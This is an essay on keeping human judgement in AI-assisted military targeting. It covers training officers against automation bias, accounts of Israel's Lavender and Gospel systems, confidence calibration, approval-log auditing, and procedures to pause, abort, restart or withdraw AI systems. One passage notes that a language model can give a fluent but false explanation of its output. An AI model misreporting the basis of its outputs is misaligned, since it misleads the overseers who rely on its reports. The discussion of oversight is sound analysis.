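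War on the Rocks also argues that doctrine, evaluation criteria and commanders' attitudes determine whether people treat judgement as an obligation or as a source of delay. A commander's course should therefore include an exercise in which a captain refuses a strike that looks sound. If the commander first asks why the queue has slowed down, the captain will remember that longer than anything in the syllabus.

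### How many planted errors an officer must catch

If the brigade wants to be 95 per cent confident that an officer misses fewer than 10 per cent of planted errors, it has to plant at least 29 and the officer has to catch them all. An officer who misses exactly 10 per cent has a 0.9 chance of catching each error, so the chance of catching 29 in a row is 0.9 to the power of 29, or about 4.7 per cent. With 28 errors it is 5.2 per cent, just above the 5 per cent limit. If the brigade allows one miss, it has to plant at least 46 errors.

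Many good officers would fail this test on their first attempt. Someone who misses only 5 per cent of errors has a 23 per cent chance of catching all 29. Unlimited retakes would defeat the purpose, because a weak officer would eventually pass by luck. A longer test that permits a few misses is better.

A 10 per cent miss rate is also a modest standard. If 5 per cent of the brigade's 240 daily recommendations were wrong, officers who missed one in ten of those 12 errors would let through slightly more than one a day. To show that the miss rate is below 1 per cent, an officer would have to catch 299 planted errors without a miss, which is hardly practical. Testing officers cannot make up for a poor system, so the brigade has to reduce the number of errors that reach them, by improving the software or requiring better evidence.

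The total can also hide a weakness in spotting one failure mode. If the 29 errors cover five failure modes, each gets about six. Catching all six spoofed targets shows only that the officer's miss rate for spoofing is probably below 39 per cent. Showing that it is below 10 per cent for every failure mode would take 145 planted errors. These figures hold only if planted errors are about as hard to spot as real ones, and an enemy will try to make the real ones harder.

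An officer could catch every error by rejecting every recommendation. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) therefore argues that tests of AI use should measure both whether people catch errors and whether they leave correct output alone. The brigade might fail anyone who refuses more than a tenth of the sound recommendations without a good reason. A blurred image should count as a good reason if the officer asks for another one.

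Testing an officer on a realistic mix of correct and incorrect recommendations takes a long time. If one recommendation in 20 contains an error, a test with 29 errors needs 580 cases, which take 58 hours at six minutes each, or nearly five full watches. If a quarter of the cases contain errors, the test needs only 116 cases and takes under 12 hours, but the officer will soon expect errors and check more carefully than on an ordinary night. A reasonable compromise is to use the short version before an officer's first watch and then add a few realistic cases to training each week.

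### Keeping the skill to work without the software

An officer who passes a test may no longer be able to do the work six months later. Hawley describes how operators who mostly monitor a system become slower to notice trouble and take control, and can eventually lose basic skills. Simulators help, but routine sessions may not prepare people for the extreme situations where intervention is most needed. Dobos and colleagues discuss a related worry, "moral deskilling", in which people who leave ethical decisions to software gradually lose the ability to make them. Their experiment did not test for this, and a loss that takes years would be hard to detect in one short session of film clips.

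The brigade could have each officer spend one training day a month with the recommendations switched off. The officer would use maps, raw images and reports to decide what the objects were and whether a strike would be lawful. This would also prepare the cell to work when jamming or a fault disables the software.

Practice without the tool does not always restore independent judgement. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* reports experiments in which people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors after the researchers removed it. An officer who has spent six months with software that mistakes lorries for launchers may make the same mistake without it. Instructors therefore need to mark manual work against ground truth, such as a later site inspection, and never against the software's old answers. New officers should also learn to read images by hand before they first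 see the software's scores.

How long officers stay in post matters as much as the courses they take. If an officer takes four months to become good at this work and moves on after six, the cell spends most of its time relying on people who are still learning. Hawley blamed ordinary Army personnel practices for this problem in Patriot units. Officers who stay in post longer miss other experience and perhaps promotion, so the brigade cannot fix the problem alone.

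### What existing duties leave out

The Political Declaration's training commitment and a May 2025 draft from the Geneva talks both single out automation bias, which states would, under the draft, "detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible". Neither passage, as quoted by Kahn and colleagues, mentions the opposite error of rejecting sound advice. An army that only warned its officers about trusting AI too much could meet these aims and still produce officers who ignore its sound advice.

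The Department of Defense directive leaves out targeting software. U.S. Senate bill S. 4656 would require "sufficient" training for it, but that could mean a week of training with planted errors or a 40-minute slide presentation. The HALO Act's quarterly review has a more definite schedule, but if an update arrived the day after a review, crews could use the new version for almost three months before the next one.

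None of these instruments specifies how many errors a trained person should catch. Congress would be unwise to put the number 29 into law, since the right standard depends on the weapon and the likely harm. It could instead require the Pentagon to set a standard for each high-consequence application, test people against it and record the results by software version.

A brigade at war may not have 58 hours to train each officer, but it can still base what it permits on what its people have practised. For example, if nobody on the watch has trained with spoofed targets, the commander's order can require an analyst to check every launcher before the officer approves a strike.

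## Giving the decision-maker evidence and time

Even a well-trained officer can judge only the information they are shown, and only if they have time to examine it. U.S. Senate bill S. 4656 would give decision-makers access to the basis for significant outputs, where technically feasible, but it has no rule on how much time they get to review it. A practical test of any review is whether the officer would probably have decided differently if the recommendation had been wrong, because if they would have approved the strike either way, their approval involved no judgement.

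### The accounts of Lavender and the Gospel

The most detailed public account of reviews that may have failed this test concerns Israeli targeting in Gaza. In April 2024, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew site Local Call published interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with AI targeting during the war. AI Incident Database's *‘Lavender’* (2024) is an archived copy.

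According to these officers, Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant, by comparing their data with that of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Changing phones often or sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant could raise a score. At its peak Lavender marked 37,000 people, most of them supposedly junior. A second system, the Gospel, marks buildings and other structures.

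The officers said that the army approved sweeping use of Lavender about two weeks into the war. Analysts had checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that 90 per cent were correctly linked to Hamas. From then on, a senior officer whom the article calls B. spent about 20 seconds on each name and reviewed dozens a day. B. checked only that the target was a man, since the armed groups have no women, and claimed to have "zero added value as a human".

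The content of B.'s check mattered as much as its length. Listening for a man's voice could reveal that the software had marked a woman by mistake, but not that it had marked a civilian man, even if the officer listened for an hour. By B.'s account, most of Lavender's errors were of the second kind, often because a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or a stranger.

The evidence does not support an exact count of the innocent people on the list, such as the 3,700 that 10 per cent of 37,000 would give. The length of the list depended on the score needed to get on it. B. said officers lowered that threshold on days when they ran short of targets, and the software then began to mark police and civil defence workers. The 90 per cent came from one sample, so it may not have held afterwards. The length of the list also does not show how many of the people on it the army attacked.

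### What later reporting has settled

The IDF, Israel's armed forces, rejected much of this in a statement to *The Guardian*. It denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one. It described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it could attack. It also said that its directives required analysts to examine each target independently and that it assessed the expected civilian harm for every strike. Fortune (2024) noted that it could not verify the unnamed officers' claims. But Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) points out that the army does not appear to deny using digital tools to produce targets on a large scale.

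In December 2024 *The Washington Post* published an investigation based on documents and interviews with more than a dozen people. Three people familiar with the systems confirmed that Lavender scores individuals on how likely they are to be militants. +972 had also obtained footage of a 2023 lecture in which an Israeli intelligence commander described ranking people and choosing a threshold. This evidence makes it hard to accept the claim that the army had no tool for predicting who was a militant.

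The evidence on review times is more mixed. The *Post* reported that vetting took anywhere from three minutes to five hours. *Data-driven deaths* (The National, 2025) describes a 20-second review for "time constrained" targets, and systems that the army routinely ran at confidence levels as low as 80 per cent. At the start of the war, the army cut the number of pieces of human intelligence required to support each Lavender prediction from two to one. One person said that at certain times the only corroboration required was that the target was male, and a soldier described poorly trained colleagues who attacked people with no corroboration. So the checks seem to have failed in some cases, but 20 seconds was probably not the norm for every target.

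Nobody outside the army has established Lavender's real error rate or how many people died because of it. +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians* covers a different intelligence database, with 47,653 names, whose existence the army confirmed. Sources told the magazine that these names came from the armed groups' own documents, so the database cannot establish either figure for Lavender.

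The Gospel is less disputed, because the army publicized it. Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff, said that analysts had once produced 50 new targets in Gaza a year and that the system produced 100 a day. In November 2023 the army announced that the system had helped it bomb 12,000 targets. According to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023), the military also claimed that the system reduced civilian casualties, while critics called it unproven at best.

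The *Post* reported that the army's target centre had a staff of about 300. If all of them had vetted names for 12 hours a day, 37,000 names would have taken half a day at three minutes each, or 51 days at five hours each. The analysts could not choose which pace to work at, because commanders had set both the staffing and the demand for targets.

### The airliner the Vincennes shot down

Time and data are not enough if people misread the data. On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military jets also used. The airliner climbed along a commercial route, transmitting a civilian identification code. Seven minutes after take-off the cruiser shot it down, killing all 290 people on board.

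A Navy investigation under Rear Admiral William Fogarty compared the crew's reports with the ship's computer recordings. Crew members had told the captain, Will Rogers, that an Iranian F-14 fighter was descending towards the ship. The recordings showed an aircraft that was climbing and transmitting a civilian code. Fogarty's team concluded that stress and the expectation of an attack had led people to distort what they read. One operator may also have picked up a military code from a different aircraft that was on the ground at Bandar Abbas.

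Rogers was in a gun battle and had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. The ship's displays made his task harder. The large screens showed where the aircraft was but not its altitude, which appeared on a small readout. Somebody had to compare successive readings to tell whether the plane was climbing. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, wanted the vital data placed so that a captain and his assistants would not have to keep shifting their attention between displays.

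The brigade's officer could make the same mistake even with a file that contains everything needed to refuse a strike. "Image captured 04:12" is correct, but a tired officer at 07:20 has to subtract to notice that the picture is three hours old. It would be better to display "3 hours 8 minutes old" in large type beside the picture.

### What a confidence score means

A confidence score is a number, usually between 0 and 1, that a model attaches to its output. A score of 0.94 means a 94 per cent chance of being right only if the score is calibrated, meaning that 94 per cent of all objects with that score are what the software calls them. In general, a calibrated score satisfies P(correct | score = *s*) = *s*. Testers check calibration by grouping past outputs with similar scores and counting how many in each group were right. They need to know the truth about each case, so they cannot use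 strikes that nobody investigated afterwards.

A score can be calibrated overall but inaccurate for a particular kind of place. Suppose all 240 of the invented brigade's daily recommendations score 0.94, and 94 per cent of them are correct. The recommendations might be correct for 98 per cent of the 200 objects in open ground but only 74 per cent of the 40 in woodland. An officer looking at an object in woodland sees the same 0.94, but the chance of a mistake is about one in four.

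A system can also lose its calibration when conditions change. Airwars says that factors such as snow, dense foliage and decoys hinder Maven, the main US targeting system, and that its accuracy can drop in deserts where the weather quickly alters the landscape.

Success in battle can also make the software's score too high. Suppose testers calibrated the score when half the objects the software examined were launchers. A score of 0.94 then meant a 94 per cent chance that an object was a launcher, or odds of about 16 to 1. If the brigade destroys most of the launchers, so that only one object in ten is a launcher, the odds fall by a factor of nine. The same picture with the same score then has only a 64 per cent chance of showing a launcher. The software may therefore become least reliable just when commanders are pressing hardest for more targets, as B. said they did in Gaza.

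### Evidence that does not come from the model

Even if the score is perfectly calibrated, about 14 of the 240 daily recommendations (6 per cent) will be wrong, or seven in each watch. The officer cannot use the score to find them, because right and wrong recommendations have the same score. That takes evidence that the model did not produce and that would not be corrupted by whatever caused the model's error.

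Suppose a second sensor confirms 95 per cent of correct identifications and 20 per cent of wrong ones. It would confirm only about three of the 14 errors, and the officer would have to recheck 11 correct recommendations. But if the second source is another algorithm analysing the same image, it might confirm 90 per cent of the wrong identifications, or about 13 of the 14. The screen would show two sources in agreement in both cases.

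People can share an error as well. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls commanding a US Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009. Some 20 hours into a firefight, radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, but they fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. The snipers and gunners were probably less independent than they seemed, since both were watching the same smoky ridge and expecting an attack. Ramos opposes letting machines make such decisions, but thinks that software that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome.

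### What to put on the screen

An officer first needs to know the source of each claim. In the Israeli system, analysts could click through to the information behind a prediction, but reports to senior commanders did not show whether a finding came from an algorithm or a person. "Everything was treated as the same," a former senior official told the *Post*. An internal audit had found that some of the Arabic-language tools misinterpreted slang, and one system could not distinguish conversations about watermelons from those that used the word as code for a bomb. A commander who knew that a finding relied on machine translation could have asked an Arabic speaker to check it.

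The officer also needs to know how old the data is, which version of the model is in use, and how it performed in tests under similar conditions. Knowing that version 4.2 has not been tested in snow is more useful than seeing the score to another decimal place.

Contrary evidence is harder to display because somebody has to look for it. Before the Minab school strike in Iran, the military missed a note that identified the target as a school, according to The Decoder. Software is well suited to searching old files for such notes. The screen should distinguish "searched, nothing found" from "not searched", since an empty box could mean either.

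Nearby protected sites, such as clinics and schools, should appear on the same map as the target, along with the map's date. Simple symbols can be dangerous. A soldier described to the *Post* a program that estimated how many people were in a building by counting mobile phones. It showed a green light if occupancy was 25 per cent or less, which was low enough for a commander to consider bombing. In a building with 40 residents, green could mean ten people were at home. The method also missed children without phones and anyone whose battery had run out. A commander who saw "up to 10 people, children not counted" would have found the decision harder but would have known more about who might be inside.

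All this takes time to read. In the invented cell, an officer might spend half a minute on the recommendation, then a minute each on the original image, the second sensor, the surroundings, the contrary evidence and the expected civilian harm. Recording the decision takes another half minute. That adds up to exactly six minutes, so one question to an analyst would put the officer behind. A commander should time these checks in exercises and limit the number of recommendations to fit.

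Industry is instead moving toward less time per target. In a clip broadcast by Democracy Now! in March 2026, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, recalled that 50 to 100 people took six months to plan about 1,000 targets for the 2003 Iraq war. In the current conflict, he said, one person did the equivalent work for about 2,000 targets in two weeks. At 12 hours a day, that is about five minutes per target. Sankar sells the software, and he was describing planning rather than approval, but someone still has to review that person's work.

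### Whether explanations help

If an officer has too little time to examine the evidence, a short explanation from the software might seem a good substitute. It could be a list of features that raised the score, a highlighted part of the image or a paragraph of text. Officers do need explanations, because many models are what the Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* calls black boxes, whose workings even their designers don't understand.

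*Black Box Warfare* reports the two most relevant experiments, in which Israeli military personnel trusted software less than human intelligence officers until they saw more detail. According to the abstract, which Schneier reproduces, "explainable AI" features reduced this aversion and promoted "more thoughtful evaluations". A commenter on Schneier's post described the added detail as three points of source data. If so, participants received evidence they could weigh for themselves rather than an account of the model's reasoning. The same commenter noted that more vengeful participants approved more strikes, and changing the display is unlikely to fix that.

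Explanations can make officers more willing to approve recommendations without improving their judgement. Suppose officers approve 70 of 100 sound recommendations and 30 of 100 bad ones. If explanations raise those figures to 85 and 45, the officers have only become more trusting, whereas a change to 85 and 15 would mean they had become better at telling good recommendations from bad. An experiment can distinguish these results only if it includes recommendations known to be wrong. The closing of the approval gap in the Israeli study does not show which change occurred.

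The Australian experiment by Dobos and colleagues did include wrong labels, but the labels only named objects and gave no reasons. In one set of films, the trainee officers were far more likely to decide wrongly when the stranger carried a camera than when he carried a rifle. Correct labels should have helped most in the camera films, but labels made no significant difference. The 2025 review of civilian research on human-AI teams also found that explanations do not reliably help. So recent evidence that explanations can raise trust is stronger than the evidence that they improve decisions.

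A language model can also give a fluent but false explanation. For example, it can write that it identified a launcher "by its elevated rails" when the score depended on the tyre tracks. A link to the original image is therefore safer for the brigade than a paragraph about it, as long as the officer has a minute to open the link.

### Ninety seconds at 2:47 in the morning

The Australian commander in The Cove's scenario has 90 seconds to judge the partner country's recommendation, which arrives at 02:47 with a confidence of 0.94. The target is one of seven on a list. The commander improvises a question for the partner's intelligence staff and approves the strike. It goes well, but the commander spends the next six months thinking about it.

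That good result is weak evidence of good judgement. If 0.94 is calibrated, a commander who approved everything without reading it would hit the right target 94 times in 100. If the errors were independent, the chance of at least one mistake across all seven targets would be 35 per cent.

The article's spoken check covers the recommendation, score, model and data source, and might take 20 seconds. It makes the commander less likely to overlook that the data came from a partner. But a commander can correctly repeat a score of "point nine four" without knowing whether anyone has calibrated it, so the operator should also say whether anyone has tested the model in these conditions.

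The article also proposes five questions for the legal adviser to put to the commander:

1. Does our own verification, without the AI, show that this is a lawful target?
2. Is the strike still proportionate, given the estimate of civilian harm?
3. Where did the data come from, and does it carry any warning flags, such as a recent model update?
4. Do Australian rules of engagement authorise the strike, whatever standard the partner's tool reflects?
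5. What would you ask if you had ten more seconds?

They are good questions, but the legal adviser has only 30 seconds. In the article's wording, they total 76 words, which take about half a minute just to say aloud. Answering them would take time from the 40 seconds left for looking at the evidence.

Before the target appears, lawyers can settle the fourth question when the coalition agrees to share the tool, and most of the third at the start of each watch. The first two depend on the particular strike and deserve nearly all the available time. The fifth is the most useful, because a real answer to it gives the commander a reason to wait. If ten more seconds would not jeopardise the attack, the commander should take them. The article reminds officers that they "can say no", and the commander should let the target go if waiting would jeopardise the attack and the missing fact could make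 the strike unlawful.

### What approval logs can reveal

A headquarters that cannot watch every review can look for patterns in the logs. Each sign below is a reason to look more closely, but it can have an innocent cause.

| Pattern in the log | Worrying explanation | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| An officer approves nearly everything | The officer is not really reviewing | Analysts have already removed the weak cases |
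| Review times hardly vary | Difficult cases get no extra thought | The software locks the button for a fixed time |
| Approval comes before anyone opens the image | The officer relies on the score | The officer watched the live video on another screen |
| Refusals become rarer late in the watch | Fatigue, or pressure to clear the queue | Night-time cases are simpler |

Suppose the log shows that an officer approved all 120 recommendations in a watch. If 6 per cent of recommendations are wrong and the errors are independent, the chance that all 120 were right is about one in 1,700, so the officer almost certainly approved at least one wrong one. But negligence depends on what a careful officer would have noticed with the same evidence and time. If the software had labelled a convincing decoy as a target and the second sensor was broken, a careful officer might have approved it too. If the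 commander had allowed only 67 seconds for each case, the log would be stronger evidence against the commander than against the officer.

Investigators can learn more by giving a sample of the files to a second officer who does not know the original decisions. If that officer refuses 10 of 50 cases that the first one approved, someone should ask why. A log of what the first officer could see at the time also helps, because a database corrected since then will make a mistake look more obvious than it was. The Cove's proposed record of each AI-derived strike would cover the model, its score, the evidence used to verify the target and any flag on the training data.

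Commanders should be careful about turning these patterns into performance targets. An officer who knows that headquarters checks for overly short reviews can leave a file open without reading it, and one who has to refuse 5 per cent of cases will refuse some just to meet the target.

### When a slower review costs lives

Supporters of faster targeting argue that delay also leads to deaths. Blaise Misztal of the Jewish Institute for National Security of America told the *Post* that the faster Israel removes enemy capabilities, the shorter a war will be and the fewer casualties it will have. The IDF told the newspaper that its tools had, if anything, reduced collateral damage and made the human-led process more accurate.

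The argument can be right in individual cases. Suppose an extra two-minute check would catch half of the brigade's wrong recommendations, and that a strike on a wrong target kills two civilians on average. If 6 per cent of recommendations are wrong, the check saves an average of 0.06 lives per case. Suppose also that a real launcher kills one person on average if it fires during the check. The check then saves lives overall only if the chance of the launcher firing in those two minutes is below about 6 per cent. The chance is probably that low for a launcher parked under a net, but not for one that is raising its rails. These numbers are invented, and the law does not let a commander attack a probable civilian because the averages look favourable. But the law requires only feasible precautions, and less is feasible when a launcher is about to fire.

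The argument is much weaker for targets that are not about to attack. The officers who spoke to +972 said the army bombed suspected junior militants at home at night because they were easier to find there. The IDF rejects the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. If the officers are right about even some of those strikes, another hour of checking would rarely have exposed anyone to an immediate attack.

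Software also saves so much time in finding targets that the whole process can stay fast even with careful review. A former Israeli military leader said that the Gospel's image tools compressed a week of work into 30 minutes. If that week was 40 hours, adding 30 minutes of review would still leave the process about 40 times faster than before. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that Israel used AI more for speed than for accuracy. Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the IDF who supports military AI, told the *Post* that the technology was a "game-changer" for pace, but he did not think it was one for quality.

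Faster targeting may not shorten a war if the army uses the time it saves to attack more targets. Shereshevsky, who worked on the Israeli experiments, and the legal scholar Yuval Shany argue that this could happen even if every strike is lawful. The law permits attacks on military targets but does not require them, and armies have often held back partly because they could not find or strike everything. As a remedy, they consider presuming that an AI-assisted strike is illegal if civilian harm exceeds a fixed threshold, or allowing such strikes only against high-value targets. Shereshevsky admits that high value would be hard to define and that an enemy might respond by moving more of its forces among civilians. He presents the argument as theory and says it is still an open question whether armies without such software would cause much less destruction.

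The brigade commander can set different review times for different cases. The order could allow a 90-second review for a launcher that is visibly preparing to fire, and require the full six minutes or more for everything else. A person should confirm from live video that the launcher is preparing to fire. If the software's urgency ranking decides which cases get the short review, a lorry misidentified as a launcher could get the least scrutiny.

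## Pausing, overriding and shutting down the system

U.S. Senate bill S. 4656 would give decision-makers the authority and practical ability to stop an AI application "when required by law, policy, or operational circumstances". An officer might need this after learning that a strike approved a minute earlier was a mistake. The bill lists pausing, overriding, deactivating and terminating together, although cancelling one attack is very different from removing software from a whole army. Before deployment, the Pentagon would also have to tell operators which circumstances require them to stop the system, and prepare a fallback for when it fails. The bill does not specify who may turn the system back on.

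### Four powers to stop

The table shows how the invented brigade might divide these powers.

| Power | Who holds it | Trigger | How the order reaches the system | What replaces the lost function | Who may restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject one output | Watch officer | Thin, old or contradictory evidence | A button that also keeps the same object out of the queue | A second look by an analyst, or no strike | Watch officer, on new evidence |
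| Abort one engagement | Operator or watch officer | People near the target, or a lost track | Radio command to the munition | The munition circles or flies to a disposal area | Watch officer, with a fresh approval |
| Pause the system in a unit or theatre | Watch officer for the cell; brigade or theatre commander for anything wider | A confirmed misidentification, suspected tampering, or behaviour nobody can explain | Orders to every cell, and a switch that stops new recommendations | Analysts find targets by hand | The commander responsible for the paused units, once stated conditions are met |
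| Withdraw it from service | The senior official who approved it | A fault that new limits or training cannot fix | Written order; administrators remove the software from each network | An older tool, another supplier's product or more staff | The senior official, after a full new approval |

Software that rescans a wood every few minutes may recommend a lorry at 06:10 that an officer rejected at 05:50, and the next watch may approve it without knowing about the rejection. The system should therefore attach each rejection and its reason to the object, and recommend that object again only when it has new evidence.

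A pause has to cover actions already under way as well as new recommendations. When the watch officer stops new recommendations, two approved strikes may be waiting for launch, a munition may be in the air, and the cell may have already sent a list of targets to an artillery unit. The pause order should cancel the waiting approvals, tell the operator what to do with the munition and recall the list. Otherwise the artillery unit could fire an hour later at a target recommended by software that the brigade no longer trusts.

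Withdrawing a system can take months. On 27 February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using products from the AI company Anthropic immediately, but allowed the Pentagon and similar agencies a six-month phase-out. The Treasury had removed the company's models from its systems by the end of the following week, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon gave its components 180 days. The brigade's software would produce 43,200 recommendations in that time, so if a dangerous fault prompted the withdrawal, commanders also need to pause the software while administrators remove it.

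### Conditions for restarting

Whoever orders a pause should write down what would end it. With an order to pause "until further notice", the next watch won't know what has to happen before the system can restart, and a busy commander may end the pause because the queue is growing. A better condition would be "until testers have found why version 4.2 labelled an ambulance as a launcher, and it has passed 200 old cases that include medical vehicles".

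A pause can end by accident. In 2003, Patriot crews shot down an F-18 after an order to "ready" the launchers restored automatic fire, although no one had decided that this was safe again. An order to restart should therefore name the functions that will resume, and the crew should repeat them back.

Restarting the system should usually be harder than stopping it, but if every pause led to two days of paperwork, officers would stop pausing it. The watch officer could be allowed to halt recommendations for up to 30 minutes and resume them with a log entry. At ten recommendations an hour, a 30-minute pause would delay about five. The brigade commander would handle longer pauses and any pause after a confirmed misidentification.

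The HALO Act, the other U.S. Senate bill, requires an evaluation before a weapon resumes a single engagement that it had to stop, but does not require one before a system resumes after a commander has paused it across a brigade.

### Authority without ability

The authority to stop a system and the practical ability to stop it in time often belong to different people. A contractor who runs the servers might be able to switch off targeting software for 20 brigades but have no authority to do so. The watch officer has the authority to stop it in one brigade but may not know how to reach the contractor.

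A brigade that depends on the software can also lose the practical ability to stop it. Suppose its analysts can prepare only 20 targets a day by hand, or fewer if they have not practised for months. A commander under attack will be reluctant to give up the other 220 that the software makes possible, even with good evidence of a fault. Commanders are more likely to pause the software if they have a working fallback, which is a good reason for S. 4656 to require one.

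Rank can also delay an abort, because a sergeant who sees a child on the screen may hesitate to interrupt a colonel. On US Army firing ranges, anyone, including the most junior soldier, may call a cease-fire if they see something unsafe, and everybody stops shooting. Only the people in charge of the range can let firing resume. The brigade could adopt this rule for munitions in flight by requiring the operator to turn the munition away whenever anyone in the cell calls "abort".

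Letting anyone call an abort is riskier in battle than on a range, where a false alarm wastes a few minutes. In battle, a false alarm may let a launcher escape, and an enemy could send a fake abort over the radio. The brigade should therefore accept a shouted abort from anyone in the room but require a code from anyone outside it.

### Fifty seconds

Suppose a family walks into the clearing when the munition is 1,500 metres from its target. At 30 metres a second, it will hit in 50 seconds. The table shows how an abort passes through the cell.

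| Step | Time taken | Distance left afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Someone notices the family | 15 seconds | 1,050 metres |
| The watch officer decides to abort | 10 seconds | 750 metres |
| The order reaches the operator, who sends the command | 10 seconds | 450 metres |
| The command crosses the radio link | 2 seconds | 390 metres |
| The munition turns away | 3 seconds | 300 metres |

The abort takes 40 seconds and succeeds with 10 seconds to spare. If the officer spends another 30 seconds asking a superior, the abort takes 70 seconds, and the munition hits 20 seconds before it would have turned away. The officer has the authority to abort in both cases, but in the second, asking leaves too little time for the abort to work.

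The minimum distance for an abort is the munition's speed multiplied by the time the abort takes. Here the munition must be at least 1,200 metres from impact when the family appears, or 2,100 metres if the officer consults a superior. These distances have no safety margin. If every step takes a quarter longer, an abort begun at 1,500 metres takes 50 seconds and fails, because the munition hits just as the abort finishes.

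The easiest way for the brigade to shorten the process is to let the operator abort without asking permission. That might remove the ten seconds for relaying the order, reducing the distance to 900 metres. If a second person, whose only job is to watch the area around the target, notices the family in five seconds, the distance falls further to 600 metres. Faster weapons leave much less time to abort. A missile flying at 250 metres a second covers the same 1,500 metres in six seconds, so people have to make nearly all the decisions before launch.

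The operator should turn the munition away first and discuss the alarm afterwards, because nobody can reverse a strike on the family. If the alarm was false, the munition can usually circle and attack again, provided its battery lasts and the launcher has not moved.

### Weapons that people can call off

Some existing weapons let operators call off or redirect an attack after launch. The American Switchblade loitering munition has a "wave-off" function that lets the operator abandon an attack and try again later. Operators of Israel's Harop can break off its dive and return it to circling. Teledyne FLIR's Rogue 1 can land after an aborted mission so that soldiers can reuse it. Controllers can send later versions of the Tomahawk cruise missile to a different target by satellite link.

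Many weapons have no abort function. Soldiers cannot recall an artillery shell or a Javelin anti-tank missile after firing it. An abort function also requires somewhere safe to send the weapon. If the brigade's munition turns away from the clearing and its battery dies over the village, the abort may have moved the danger to other people.

Air-defence crews use separate orders because "stop" is ambiguous once a missile is in the air. In US practice, "cease engagement" ends further firing at a target but lets missiles in flight continue. "Hold fire" is an emergency order to stop firing and, if possible, destroy missiles already in flight. The brigade needs similarly exact words, because an operator with 20 seconds left should not have to ask whether "stop the system" means rejecting the next recommendation, turning a munition away or switching off the software.

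The two Senate bills differ on whether the brigade's munition would need a way to abort in flight. S. 4656 expressly requires that operators be able to end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs, but only for operator-supervised autonomous weapons. The munition is semi-autonomous, so that clause would require only clear procedures for turning its functions on and off. The HALO Act would cover many semi-autonomous weapons and require procedures for operators to "activate, terminate, and disable all weapon system functions". Neither bill specifies how quickly those procedures must work.

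### When the link fails

An abort command doesn't work if it cannot reach the weapon, so designers have to choose in advance what the weapon does when it loses contact. It could continue towards the target a human selected, as the Switchblade's guidance system can. It could break off and fly to a disposal area, as the brigade's order requires. Or it could circle until the link returns, although this uses up its battery and may expose it to enemy fire. A fully autonomous weapon might instead look for a new target.

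The first two designs fail in opposite ways. Suppose the brigade launches 1,000 munitions, the link fails on 100 flights, and 2 per cent of all attacks need an abort. If link failures are unrelated to the need to abort and munitions continue after losing contact, two of those 100 will hit something the officer wanted to spare. If every munition breaks off when it loses contact, the brigade prevents those two strikes but loses 98 valid attacks. A commander could reasonably accept that loss near a village, but the same rule might give up a great deal for little benefit against warships on an empty sea.

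Jamming makes it harder to decide what a munition should do when it loses its link, because an enemy can cause the loss deliberately. If every munition breaks off its attack without a link, an enemy can protect a launcher from all of them by placing a jammer beside it. Heavy jamming in Ukraine has encouraged both sides to use drones that can finish an attack without contact with an operator.

It also matters when the munition loses contact. In the brigade's example, no command can take effect in the last five seconds, because the link takes two seconds and the turn takes three. If the munition loses contact then, within 150 metres of the target, it can continue because there was no real chance left to abort. If it loses contact in the first minute of a five-minute flight, it would fly for at least four minutes with nobody able to respond to what happens in the clearing.

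The HALO Act would bar autonomous weapons from choosing new targets after losing communications, extending a similar rule that the Pentagon's original 2012 directive set for semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms. But the bill would still let a munition continue out of contact for four minutes towards a target that the officer had approved. The commander could close this gap by requiring a live view before the final dive as one of the limits on the engagement. A weapon that lost communications could not then finish within its limits, and another part of the bill would arguably require it to stop.

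### Pausing a defence under attack

Stopping an attack on a parked launcher usually means missing a chance to destroy it, but stopping a defensive system can get people killed within seconds. Suppose 20 drones attack a base in ten minutes. In automatic mode, the base's guns shoot down 18. If crews must select each drone by hand, they can shoot down only ten. Pausing automatic mode for the whole attack would therefore let eight more drones through.

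There may still be a good reason to stop the guns, such as a friendly helicopter coming in to land. But the commander has options between full automatic fire and none. The crew could block fire along the helicopter's route, or tell the pilot to stay away for ten minutes. If the software is confusing helicopters with large drones, the crew could approve shots at large objects by hand and let the guns keep firing automatically at small ones.

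These narrower pauses work only if engineers have built them into the system. They also depend on knowing roughly what has gone wrong. If someone has taken control of the software, or it is firing at objects that do not exist, leaving part of the system running could be worse than stopping all of it. The commander should decide before the attack which faults justify a full stop, and have another weapon ready to replace the system.

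An enemy can also exploit the triggers for a pause. If a base always shuts down its guns after one misidentification, an enemy could disable them by causing one, perhaps with a drone that looks like a helicopter. A single odd result from a defensive system should therefore prompt a quick check by a person, not an automatic shutdown.

### Whether a supplier should be able to stop it

So far, everyone with the power to stop a system has been in the armed forces or under their control. In 2026 a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon raised the question of whether the company that supplies a model should have that power too.

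US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, against lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could do, and that existing law was not written with AI surveillance in mind. He said that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

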